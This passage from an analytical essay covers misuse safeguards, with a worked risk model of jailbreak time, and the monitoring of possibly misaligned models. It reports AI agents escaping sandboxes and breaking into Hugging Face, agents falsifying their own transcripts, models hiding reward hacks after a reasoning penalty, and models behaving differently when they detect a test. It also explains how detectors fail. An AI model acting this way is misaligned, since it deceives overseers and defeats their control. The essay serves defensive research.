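
The company also has an interest in its safeguards looking effective. Apart from one copying campaign, none of the cases in the September report involved Fable or the more restricted Mythos models. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but the report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and Fable came out only in June 2026, so the company had less than three months to detect misuse of it.

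A systematic search provides better evidence than chosen cases. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses.

### A safety case in numbers

Developers need to estimate the risk from all misusers, including those they never catch. Clymer and colleagues show how a developer might do this for one group, novices with little relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on a project that could cause large-scale harm.

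Experts first write a set of requests that represents the help such a project would need. The developer grades each answer the red team gets from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards). The results form the curves of answers against hours described earlier, and a separate team measures how many hours to add for each account ban.

Let E(r) be the hours needed to get past the safeguards for r requests, and Q the number of requests per hour that a novice would make to an unprotected assistant. The safeguards delay the novice's progress by E(r), so

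p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre(t) is the chance of success after t hours with the unprotected assistant, and p_post(t) is the chance with the protected one. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm from each success, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep working. The risk added by the release is R for the protected assistant minus R for a world without it. (The paper's formula for the world without the assistant contains p_pre, apparently by mistake.)

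Suppose 100 novices start a project each year, and every 200 hours, half of those still working give up. The project takes 1,000 hours without the AI assistant, or 400 hours and 200 requests with an assistant that has no safeguards. One in a hundred of those who finish succeeds, and each success causes £1 billion of harm. The red team needs two hours to get each answer from the assistant with safeguards, so the safeguards add 400 hours to the project.

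| Assistant | Hours to finish | Novices who finish each year | Expected harm per year | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 3.1 | £31 million | – |
| Unprotected | 400 | 25 | £250 million | £219 million |
| Protected | 800 | 6.3 | £63 million | £31 million |

If the developer has set its limit at £50 million, it can release the protected assistant. The safeguards don't have to be unbreakable. If evading them took three hours per answer, a novice would spend all 600 hours that the assistant saves on evasion, and would do as well without it.

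After the release, the red team searches the internet for new jailbreaks and can buy them on black markets. Suppose its discoveries reduce the time per answer by six minutes each month, and the added risk rises by £5 million a month, from £31 million at release to £51 million after four months. It would cross the £50 million limit about a week before the end of the fourth month. The developer needs up to a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access, so it has to start at least a week before the end of the third month, when the added risk is only about £45 million.

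Safeguards can also fail all at once. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by starting novices' projects at random times and then introducing a universal jailbreak. In their example, risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak, because the projects take a long time. A developer who needs one month to respond would therefore have two months to notice the jailbreak.

### Testing the weakest premises

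The example assumed that every answer takes two hours of evasion, but once an attacker has found a universal jailbreak, reusing it takes almost no time. The next table instead uses AISI's figure of seven hours per jailbreak.

| What the novice has to do | Hours of evasion | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|
| Find one jailbreak that works for all 200 requests | 7 | £213 million |
| Find ten, because the developer closes each after 20 answers; seven hours each | 70 | £165 million |
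| Find ten, but take six times as long as an expert | 420 | £27 million |

One lasting jailbreak makes the safeguards almost useless. Closing each jailbreak helps, but the added risk falls below the limit only if the novice is also much slower than AISI's experts. If other people share new jailbreaks as fast as the developer closes them, the novice's lack of skill no longer matters. The safety case therefore depends heavily on how quickly the developer finds and fixes jailbreaks.

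A company may take longer than two months to notice a jailbreak. The company in the card-fraud example took an average of 100 days to notice one that someone used once every five days. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, the risk would have crossed the limit by then. Their red team might find the jailbreak sooner, but it could also miss it.

Cutting off access may also come too late, because the developer can't take back an answer. In the model, novices make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from making more. But with a universal jailbreak, someone could ask all 200 questions in an evening and save the answers. This would help a novice less if they don't know what to ask until something goes wrong, which is probably common in laboratory work, but it would still make cutting off access, the developer's last resort, less effective.

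The model includes only the time that an assistant saves. If the assistant also tripled the chance of success for those who finish, from 1 to 3 per cent, the protected release in the first table would add £156 million instead of £31 million. Delay would do little to prevent this increase, because the most determined people would finish anyway and would succeed more often. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and say that developers can compensate by choosing cautious values. Developers can do that here only if someone realises that the chance of success has changed.

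The choice of baseline can hide most of the risk. Suppose another company's assistant is so easy to jailbreak that novices can already finish in 500 hours. Expected harm is £177 million a year before the developer releases anything, and its protected assistant, with which novices need 800 hours, adds nothing. Even without protections, the developer's assistant would add only £73 million. Every developer could truthfully say that its product added little while the total stayed far above the limit. This worry is realistic because Zhipu and the platform's operator both moved to models with weaker safeguards.

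The focus on novices leaves out the people in Anthropic's biology cases, who were working scientists with laboratories. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe has to show separately that its assistant can't add much risk by helping experts. This becomes harder to show as models approach expert ability in biology.

### Scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons

Detection and response works best against scams, spam and fake news, which need volume to succeed. The company with the fake dating profiles sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. If Anthropic had an independent one-in-a-million chance of noticing something wrong in each message, it would have had about a 91 per cent chance of noticing the operation in that time. The chances weren't independent, because every conversation ran on similar instructions, but such operations still leave investigators a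 lot to examine.

Anthropic can sometimes stop these operations early. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and Anthropic removed the account before the sites had built a real audience. A provider can change its filters for all users at once, and one article or message that gets through usually does little damage. But scams can ruin individual victims, and the provider rarely hears from them.

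Cyberattacks meet the three conditions only partly. They take many steps, which gives a provider several chances to notice, but the steps can happen quickly. One intruder in Anthropic's report went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. If a developer updates its filter every 24 hours, the update would come too late to stop an attack that fast.

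AI can also help attackers adapt faster. A Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. Each new antivirus signature used to delay attackers for some time, and this kind of automation could remove most of that delay.

Bans work less well when attackers use other people's accounts. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. The requests appeared to come from the keys' owners, so blocking a key would have cut off a legitimate customer while the attacker moved to another stolen key.

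Most victims of a cyberattack survive it, but a single attack can reach many victims. One group broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering it first. An attack on hospitals or a power grid could kill people before anyone had time to respond.

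Detection and response is poorly suited to biological weapons. One success could cause a catastrophe, so the developer can't count on learning from it. A user may also get useful help in very little time. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one.

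The physical work is much slower than the writing. It needs a laboratory, materials and usually months of effort, during which suppliers, colleagues or the police might notice. These obstacles give the developer's safeguards some support against a novice, but much less against a well-equipped institute whose staff believe they are doing ordinary research. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to make a safety case for harms that need only a few requests or happen too quickly for an update.

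### Restricting access and withholding capabilities

If a successful attack would do too much harm for a developer to wait and learn from it, the developer has to put its strongest protection in place before release. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. A provider can then check a person's identity and institution once, instead of trying to work out their intentions from each prompt.

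Restricting access also makes monitoring easier. In the earlier example, a detector with a 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate produced about a million false alarms in a billion conversations. If only 10,000 approved scientists could use the riskiest capabilities, and each had 100 conversations, the same detector would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Staff could review them all in 33 hours.

Limiting access to approved users gives attackers a reason to steal that access. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days as part of a failed effort to reach an unreleased Claude model. The same group had tricked people into completing genuine identity checks for other services and then taken over the verified sessions, so passing an identity check once doesn't show who is using an account later.

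A trusted institution can also be the source of the danger. A government might vouch, sincerely or not, for work such as the chikungunya research planned at a military institute. Strict rules would also exclude many honest scientists, especially those in unsupported countries or outside well-known institutions.

Withholding capability is a firmer protection, because no jailbreak can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have. A researcher planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because the classifiers on stronger models blocked the work. Anthropic judges that the two weaker models gave mostly clerical help. The protection depended on both the filters on the strong models and the limits of the weak ones. A developer could lose it by making its least protected models more capable, even if no safeguard changed.

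Developers might also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Erasing the knowledge after training is a different approach, which Shah and colleagues found technically hard to achieve. AISI describes early evidence that filtering training data can prevent some harmful capabilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is still unclear how precise or effective filtering can be in practice.

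### What remains after an open-weight release

Filtering the training data matters most for open-weight models, because almost every other safeguard depends on the developer running the model. Once people have the weights, they can switch off the classifiers and easily remove the refusal training. AISI's testers needed 20 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for an open-weight model, compared with five hours for a well-defended closed one.

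An open-weight release therefore fails two of the three conditions for any kind of misuse, because the developer sees few of the attacks and can't change the defences after release. If the model can help with something catastrophic, the release fails the third condition as well. The only remaining protections are the safeguards the developer built into the model and whatever the rest of society can provide. This may be tolerable for scams, since banks and email providers can still detect and respond to them on their own systems.

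The best closed models still lead open-weight models. In late 2025, AISI cited outside data that put the gap at four to eight months. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Safeguards on the leading models can therefore delay misuse, even if they can't prevent it indefinitely. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

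The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a closed model finds a serious software flaw and the software's maker releases a patch immediately. If organisations install it at the rate in the earlier malware example, with half of them patched after 87 days, about 62 per cent will have it after four months and 85 per cent after eight. Most organisations will then be safe from that flaw by the time an equally capable open-weight model appears. People's immunity to a new virus can't be updated in a comparable way, and preparing for such a virus would probably take much longer than eight months.

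## Monitoring models that may be misaligned

A company that monitors its own model has fuller records than any bank or email provider. It can store everything the model writes and does, along with the intermediate numbers it computes. But the company also trains the model, so its response to bad behaviour can change the adversary as well as the defence.

Much of the evidence so far concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, it might write a program that passes every test but doesn't work as intended. A model can reward hack without any hidden long-term aim, so developers can study this behavior before they face a model that has such an aim.

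### How a model adapts

Training moves a model's weights towards whatever scores better. If a monitor's verdict counts towards the score, training rewards both honest work and misbehaviour that the monitor misses. The model can therefore learn to evade the monitor without planning to, or even knowing that the monitor exists. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on many kinds of task, such as looking for whatever earns reward.

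Further training can also bring out behaviour that no test had revealed. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that a model can pass every test of its outputs and still become misaligned after a single update. The proof constructs a network with spare neurons that don't affect its answers until the update activates them, and there is no upper limit on how much misbehaviour they can store. Ordinary training may never produce such a network, but a developer can't assume that a test result still holds after an update.

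Copies of the same model version can also learn from what they read while working. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark when they escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) describes hundreds of agents looking for ways to get away with cheating on the evaluation. The agents shared a message board, so one agent's discovery could reach the others without retraining.

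Models can also learn about monitoring, more slowly, from published accounts. A company's description of its monitors can end up in the training data of later models, including its own. Anthropic's pilot risk report of October 2025 has a section on the related problem of contaminated evaluation data. Companies could publish less, but then outsiders couldn't judge whether the monitoring works. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, companies could publish the design and keep secret only what staff can easily replace, such as which sessions get an extra review.

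The most abrupt change comes when a company replaces the model with a more capable one. A monitor tuned on the old model could lose accuracy the day the new one arrives, whereas a spam filter loses accuracy over months as spammers change their methods. But the company knows the date in advance and can test the monitor on the new model first.

### One adversary in many copies

The card company in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' study had about 440 frauds a day to learn from. A developer may see only a few serious incidents a year, and the absence of incidents is harder to interpret.

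Suppose 1,000 independent fraudsters each try once to get past a bank's checks, and all fail. The bank can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 0.3 per cent. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, each with the same opportunity to switch off a safety check, and none takes it. If the copies always behave alike, the company has in effect observed one trial, and the same calculation only rules out rates above 95 per cent. Actual copies differ somewhat, because their tasks vary and their outputs are partly random, so the right bound lies between 0.3 and 95 per cent. The company learns more by varying the situation than by adding copies.

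The similarity between copies also helps the defender. If staff catch one copy misbehaving, they learn something about all of them and can withdraw every copy at once. Unlike a banned fraudster, who can open another account, a withdrawn model can't come back unless someone has copied its weights.

The first of the three conditions depends on what the records show. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, which gives a company evidence that no employer has about its staff. But the model produces that evidence itself, much as a dishonest employee may control the accounts that managers check. And as with Pérez-Acle's programs, a record can prove that a violation happened but not that one will never happen.

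The company meets the second condition easily if it responds by changing a monitor or removing a permission, since it controls both. Retraining takes longer and may make the next problem harder to detect.

The third condition becomes less secure as models become more capable and companies give them more access. One pathway to catastrophic harm listed in Anthropic's risk report is a model doing deliberately poor work across many pieces of safety research. No single piece would do much damage, so the company would have time to respond but very little to notice. If the poor work went into the monitors themselves, the company could lose its ability to detect it later.

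### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has published an example of a response that changed the model in the wrong way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. No production model came out of it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of the figures from the accompanying safety report.

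During training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while features that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

If the 26 per cent rise reflects an equal rise in hacks, the numbers per 100 initial hacks were roughly as follows.

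| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the run by the words in the reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen by more than half.

In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though it comes from only two runs. The penalised model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so reading its reasoning was still of some use. OpenAI researchers had earlier seen a model learn to hide hacks on coding tasks when they trained it against a monitor of its reasoning. Google cites its own run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

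### Discarding a run or training it further

Suppose 20 per cent of a company's training runs produce a misaligned model. The company has a detector that catches 80 per cent of those and never flags a good model. Out of 100 runs, 80 produce good models, 16 produce misaligned models that the detector catches, and 4 produce misaligned models that it misses.

The company could discard each flagged model and start new runs until a model passes. Of every 84 models that pass, 4 are bad, so the risk of ending up with a bad model is about 4.8 per cent. On average, the company needs about 1.2 runs to get a model that passes.

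The company could instead keep training each flagged model until the detector stops flagging it. If the training only teaches the 16 flagged models to get past the detector, all 20 bad models pass and the risk is still 20 per cent. Every model the company releases then has a clean result, but that result is no evidence that the model is safe.

Training might repair some of the 16. To do as well as discarding them, it would have to repair about 95 per cent of them, because a new run that passes is good 95 per cent of the time. The company would also need a way to tell repair from concealment, and it can't use the detector it trained against for this.

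Discarding works less well when bad runs are common.

| Share of runs that go wrong | Average runs until one passes | Risk after discarding flagged runs | Risk if further training only hides the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.04 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 20% | 1.2 | 4.8% | 20% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 64% | 90% |

The table assumes that each new run is independent of the last, but a company that changes only the random starting point may get the same problem again. In the extreme case, there is a 20 per cent chance that its method always produces a bad model. If the company keeps starting afresh until a model passes, it will eventually release a bad model that the detector misses, so the risk of releasing a bad model is back to 20 per cent. A company that stopped at the first flag would release a bad model only 4 per cent of the time and nothing 16 per cent of the time.

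Repeated flags therefore suggest a problem with the method. If runs failed independently, three flags in a row would happen only about 0.4 per cent of the time, so a company that gets three should probably stop and look for a common cause. Stopping is hard when each run takes months and a competitor is about to release a model.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an example of further training hiding a model's misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which is known to make models misbehave on unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, after which it gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when they added a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training, it still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions. They found a similar result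 with DeepSeek-V3.1.

The extra training helped, even with the coding prompt. But a company could have seen a score near zero and wrongly concluded that the problem was gone.

### Detectors kept out of training

AI researchers disagree about whether to train against detectors. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls training on interpretability techniques "the most forbidden technique", because a developer who does it can no longer see what the model is doing when that matters most.

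Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replies that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for what developers want. Developers already train on judgements of a model's answers, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat its internal activity differently. Some things developers care about may even be easier to specify using internal activity, such as whether the model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Whether training on internal activity is safe depends on facts that nobody has established yet.

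The essay tentatively favours using some detectors in training and keeping others for evaluation. It argues that current models are mostly helpful and honest, and that training with imperfect measures made them so. That is a fair point about models that were mostly well behaved to begin with, but it is less reassuring about a model that already has misalignment to hide.

Keeping a detector out of training can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the company in the example has a second detector that also catches 80 per cent of bad models and whose mistakes are independent of the first's. If the company trains every model until the original detector no longer flags it, and then discards any model that the second detector flags, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 4.8 per cent. If it trains against neither detector and discards any model that either one flags, the risk falls to about 1 per cent.

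As with detectors of misuse, the weak point is the assumption that detectors fail independently. Training a model to get past one detector may also get it past another that looks for similar signs. Researchers could test this by training deliberately misaligned models to get past one detector and measuring how much worse the others become at catching them.

Staff can also undermine a reserved detector without including it in the training score. Suppose they respond to each flag by adjusting the model slightly and testing it again. If the adjustments never fix the problem and the detector independently misses each new version 20 per cent of the time, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten versions passes. Companies routinely use, and need to use, evaluation results to choose between training methods, so in practice they can only limit how often they consult the reserved detector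 and record each use.

A flag is still useful if the company doesn't train on it, because staff can look for the cause. They might find and correct a task that rewards cheating, or find bad examples in the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied models trained on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. The models visibly misbehaved once between 25 and 75 per cent of the data was bad, depending on the subject. Certain features of a model's internal activity revealed the problem sooner, when its score on the misbehaviour test was still 0 per cent. A company that checked those features could clean the data before the behaviour appeared.

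### What companies watch and what they find

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a version of GPT-5.4 read each session after it ended, including the agent's reasoning and tool use. The model looked for conduct that conflicted with the user's intentions or the company's security rules, and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the system covered more than 99.9 per cent of this traffic and reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end.

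The monitor had caught every case that employees reported on their own, along with others they hadn't noticed. That is encouraging, but the cases employees notice are probably the easy ones, so the result doesn't show how many subtle cases both the monitor and employees missed.

The break-in at Hugging Face came four months later, and OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning wasn't running on the agents involved. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If that is right, the problem was missing coverage rather than a failure to recognise the attack. OpenAI had left the monitor off some of the work where it was most needed, and high average coverage can hide a gap like that.

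OpenAI reached this conclusion after the event, knowing what to look for, so it is weaker evidence than a warning at the time would have been. For the outside investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. METR found another reason for caution, which was that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better falsifications. A company can reduce this risk by storing the transcripts where its agents can't write to them.

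The investigators couldn't question the main model involved either. OpenAI told them it was a research model that even its own researchers could no longer use. A company could avoid this problem by keeping a copy of any model involved in a serious incident.

By the end of October, OpenAI had a system with more layers, which it describes in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Probes score the model's internal activity as it produces each token. A model reviews what the probes flag, and an agent then investigates the suspicious cases. Another automated investigation follows before people respond. The design resembles the cascades that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use against misuse.

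The change also means that a probe can raise an alarm while an agent is still working. If a monitor reviews a session only after it ends, an agent that works for 24 hours can do damage for all of that time before any review begins. OpenAI tests the system on recordings of past incidents and on simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and uses red teams. Few incidents have been recorded. Simulated attacks are plentiful but less realistic, and they may not resemble what a misaligned model would do.

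A monitor that looks only for known problems will miss new ones, so OpenAI has also used broad prompts that ask a reviewing model to report anything unexpected. These prompts uncovered a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which nobody at the company had predicted and which accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in use. Once staff knew about it, they could write a narrower monitor to measure how common it was.

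Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers monitoring, cheating and overreach. In tests designed to tempt it, Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring, though Dragan and Popa report that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. Only the tests provide evidence about sabotage, and if the model recognised them as tests, it might have behaved differently elsewhere.

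Anthropic has investigated unwanted behaviour by Claude and other models to find out what the models were doing and why. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions that the company saw in its evaluations and internal use.

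All these accounts come from the companies themselves, which decide what to look for and what to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how well the company oversees agents' actions on its systems. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, with about as much access as its own risk teams. These evaluators could check the runs that nobody monitored, which a company's own report is least likely to cover.

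### Reading what the model doesn't write

Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model writing down what matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This can happen without anyone training a model to hide anything. A more capable model may simply write down fewer steps, as a person who is good at arithmetic does.

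AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*, warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. The two newer models fit that warning, but they don't show how fast the techniques will degrade or whether better ones will replace them.

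Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on replacements that read internal activity directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that translates this activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns a set of internal numbers into a short text, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for close reconstructions, so the text has to carry much of the information in the numbers.

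When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed the findings with other methods. Such cases matter because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, and its written reasoning would give no hint of this.

The training rewards the text for being useful to the other copy, not for being true, so an explanation can read well and still be wrong. Probes avoid this problem because they give only a score, but they can find only what their developers trained them to look for. For example, Goodfire's probes for reward hacking rely on an internal signal that accompanies it, and a model could in principle cause harm without producing that signal.

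Anthropic already has monitors in production based on tools that translate models' internal activity. Lindsey doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. One advantage they have over reading a model's reasoning is that developers haven't yet done much training that would distort what they measure. If developers began penalising models for what the tools reveal, they could repeat Google's accident with a different kind of evidence.

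Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Given Google's experience, they may only have become less open about cheating. The best way to find out is to test the finished work without relying on what the model wrote about it.

Less cheating also makes a monitor's flags less reliable, as with detectors for rare misuse. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of sessions with cheating and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If cheating falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent of sessions, the share of flags that are correct falls from 83 to 31 per cent.

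### Better alignment or tighter limits

If monitoring is this fragile, companies might do better to spend the effort on making misaligned models rarer. In the earlier table, reducing the share of bad runs from 20 to 5 per cent lowers the risk after discarding from 4.8 to 1.0 per cent. To get the same result by improving only the detector, the company would have to catch 96 per cent of bad models instead of 80. Better alignment also helps when nobody is monitoring the models, as in July.

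In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. He worries most about training models on long tasks that involve influencing the world, because gaining resources and power helps with so many of them. In early 2024 he estimated a 20 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophic trouble from this source, and he hadn't changed his view much by late 2025.

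A company that relies on alignment alone still has to find out whether it has worked. The GPT-4o model with the hidden coding trigger would have passed the standard test. Alignment researchers need detectors to tell which of their methods work, so money spent on detectors also supports alignment research.

Hard limits on permissions are also attractive because, like other structural defences, they don't require anyone to know what the adversary is trying to do. But limits can fail, as the sandboxes did in July. They also can't prevent an agent from doing bad work within the permissions it needs. An agent that does safety research, for example, has to be able to write up results, and deliberately poor results may look like an honest failure.

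Limits on an agent's access and monitoring work better together than either does alone. If the worst thing an agent could do is delete a week of work, the company can make mistakes and learn from them, which gives detection and response time to work. The company will be under pressure to loosen the limits, because an agent with more access is more useful and its record so far is clean. But a clean record under tight limits is weak evidence about what the agent would do under looser ones, so each time the company loosens them, it has no direct experience of how the agent will behave.
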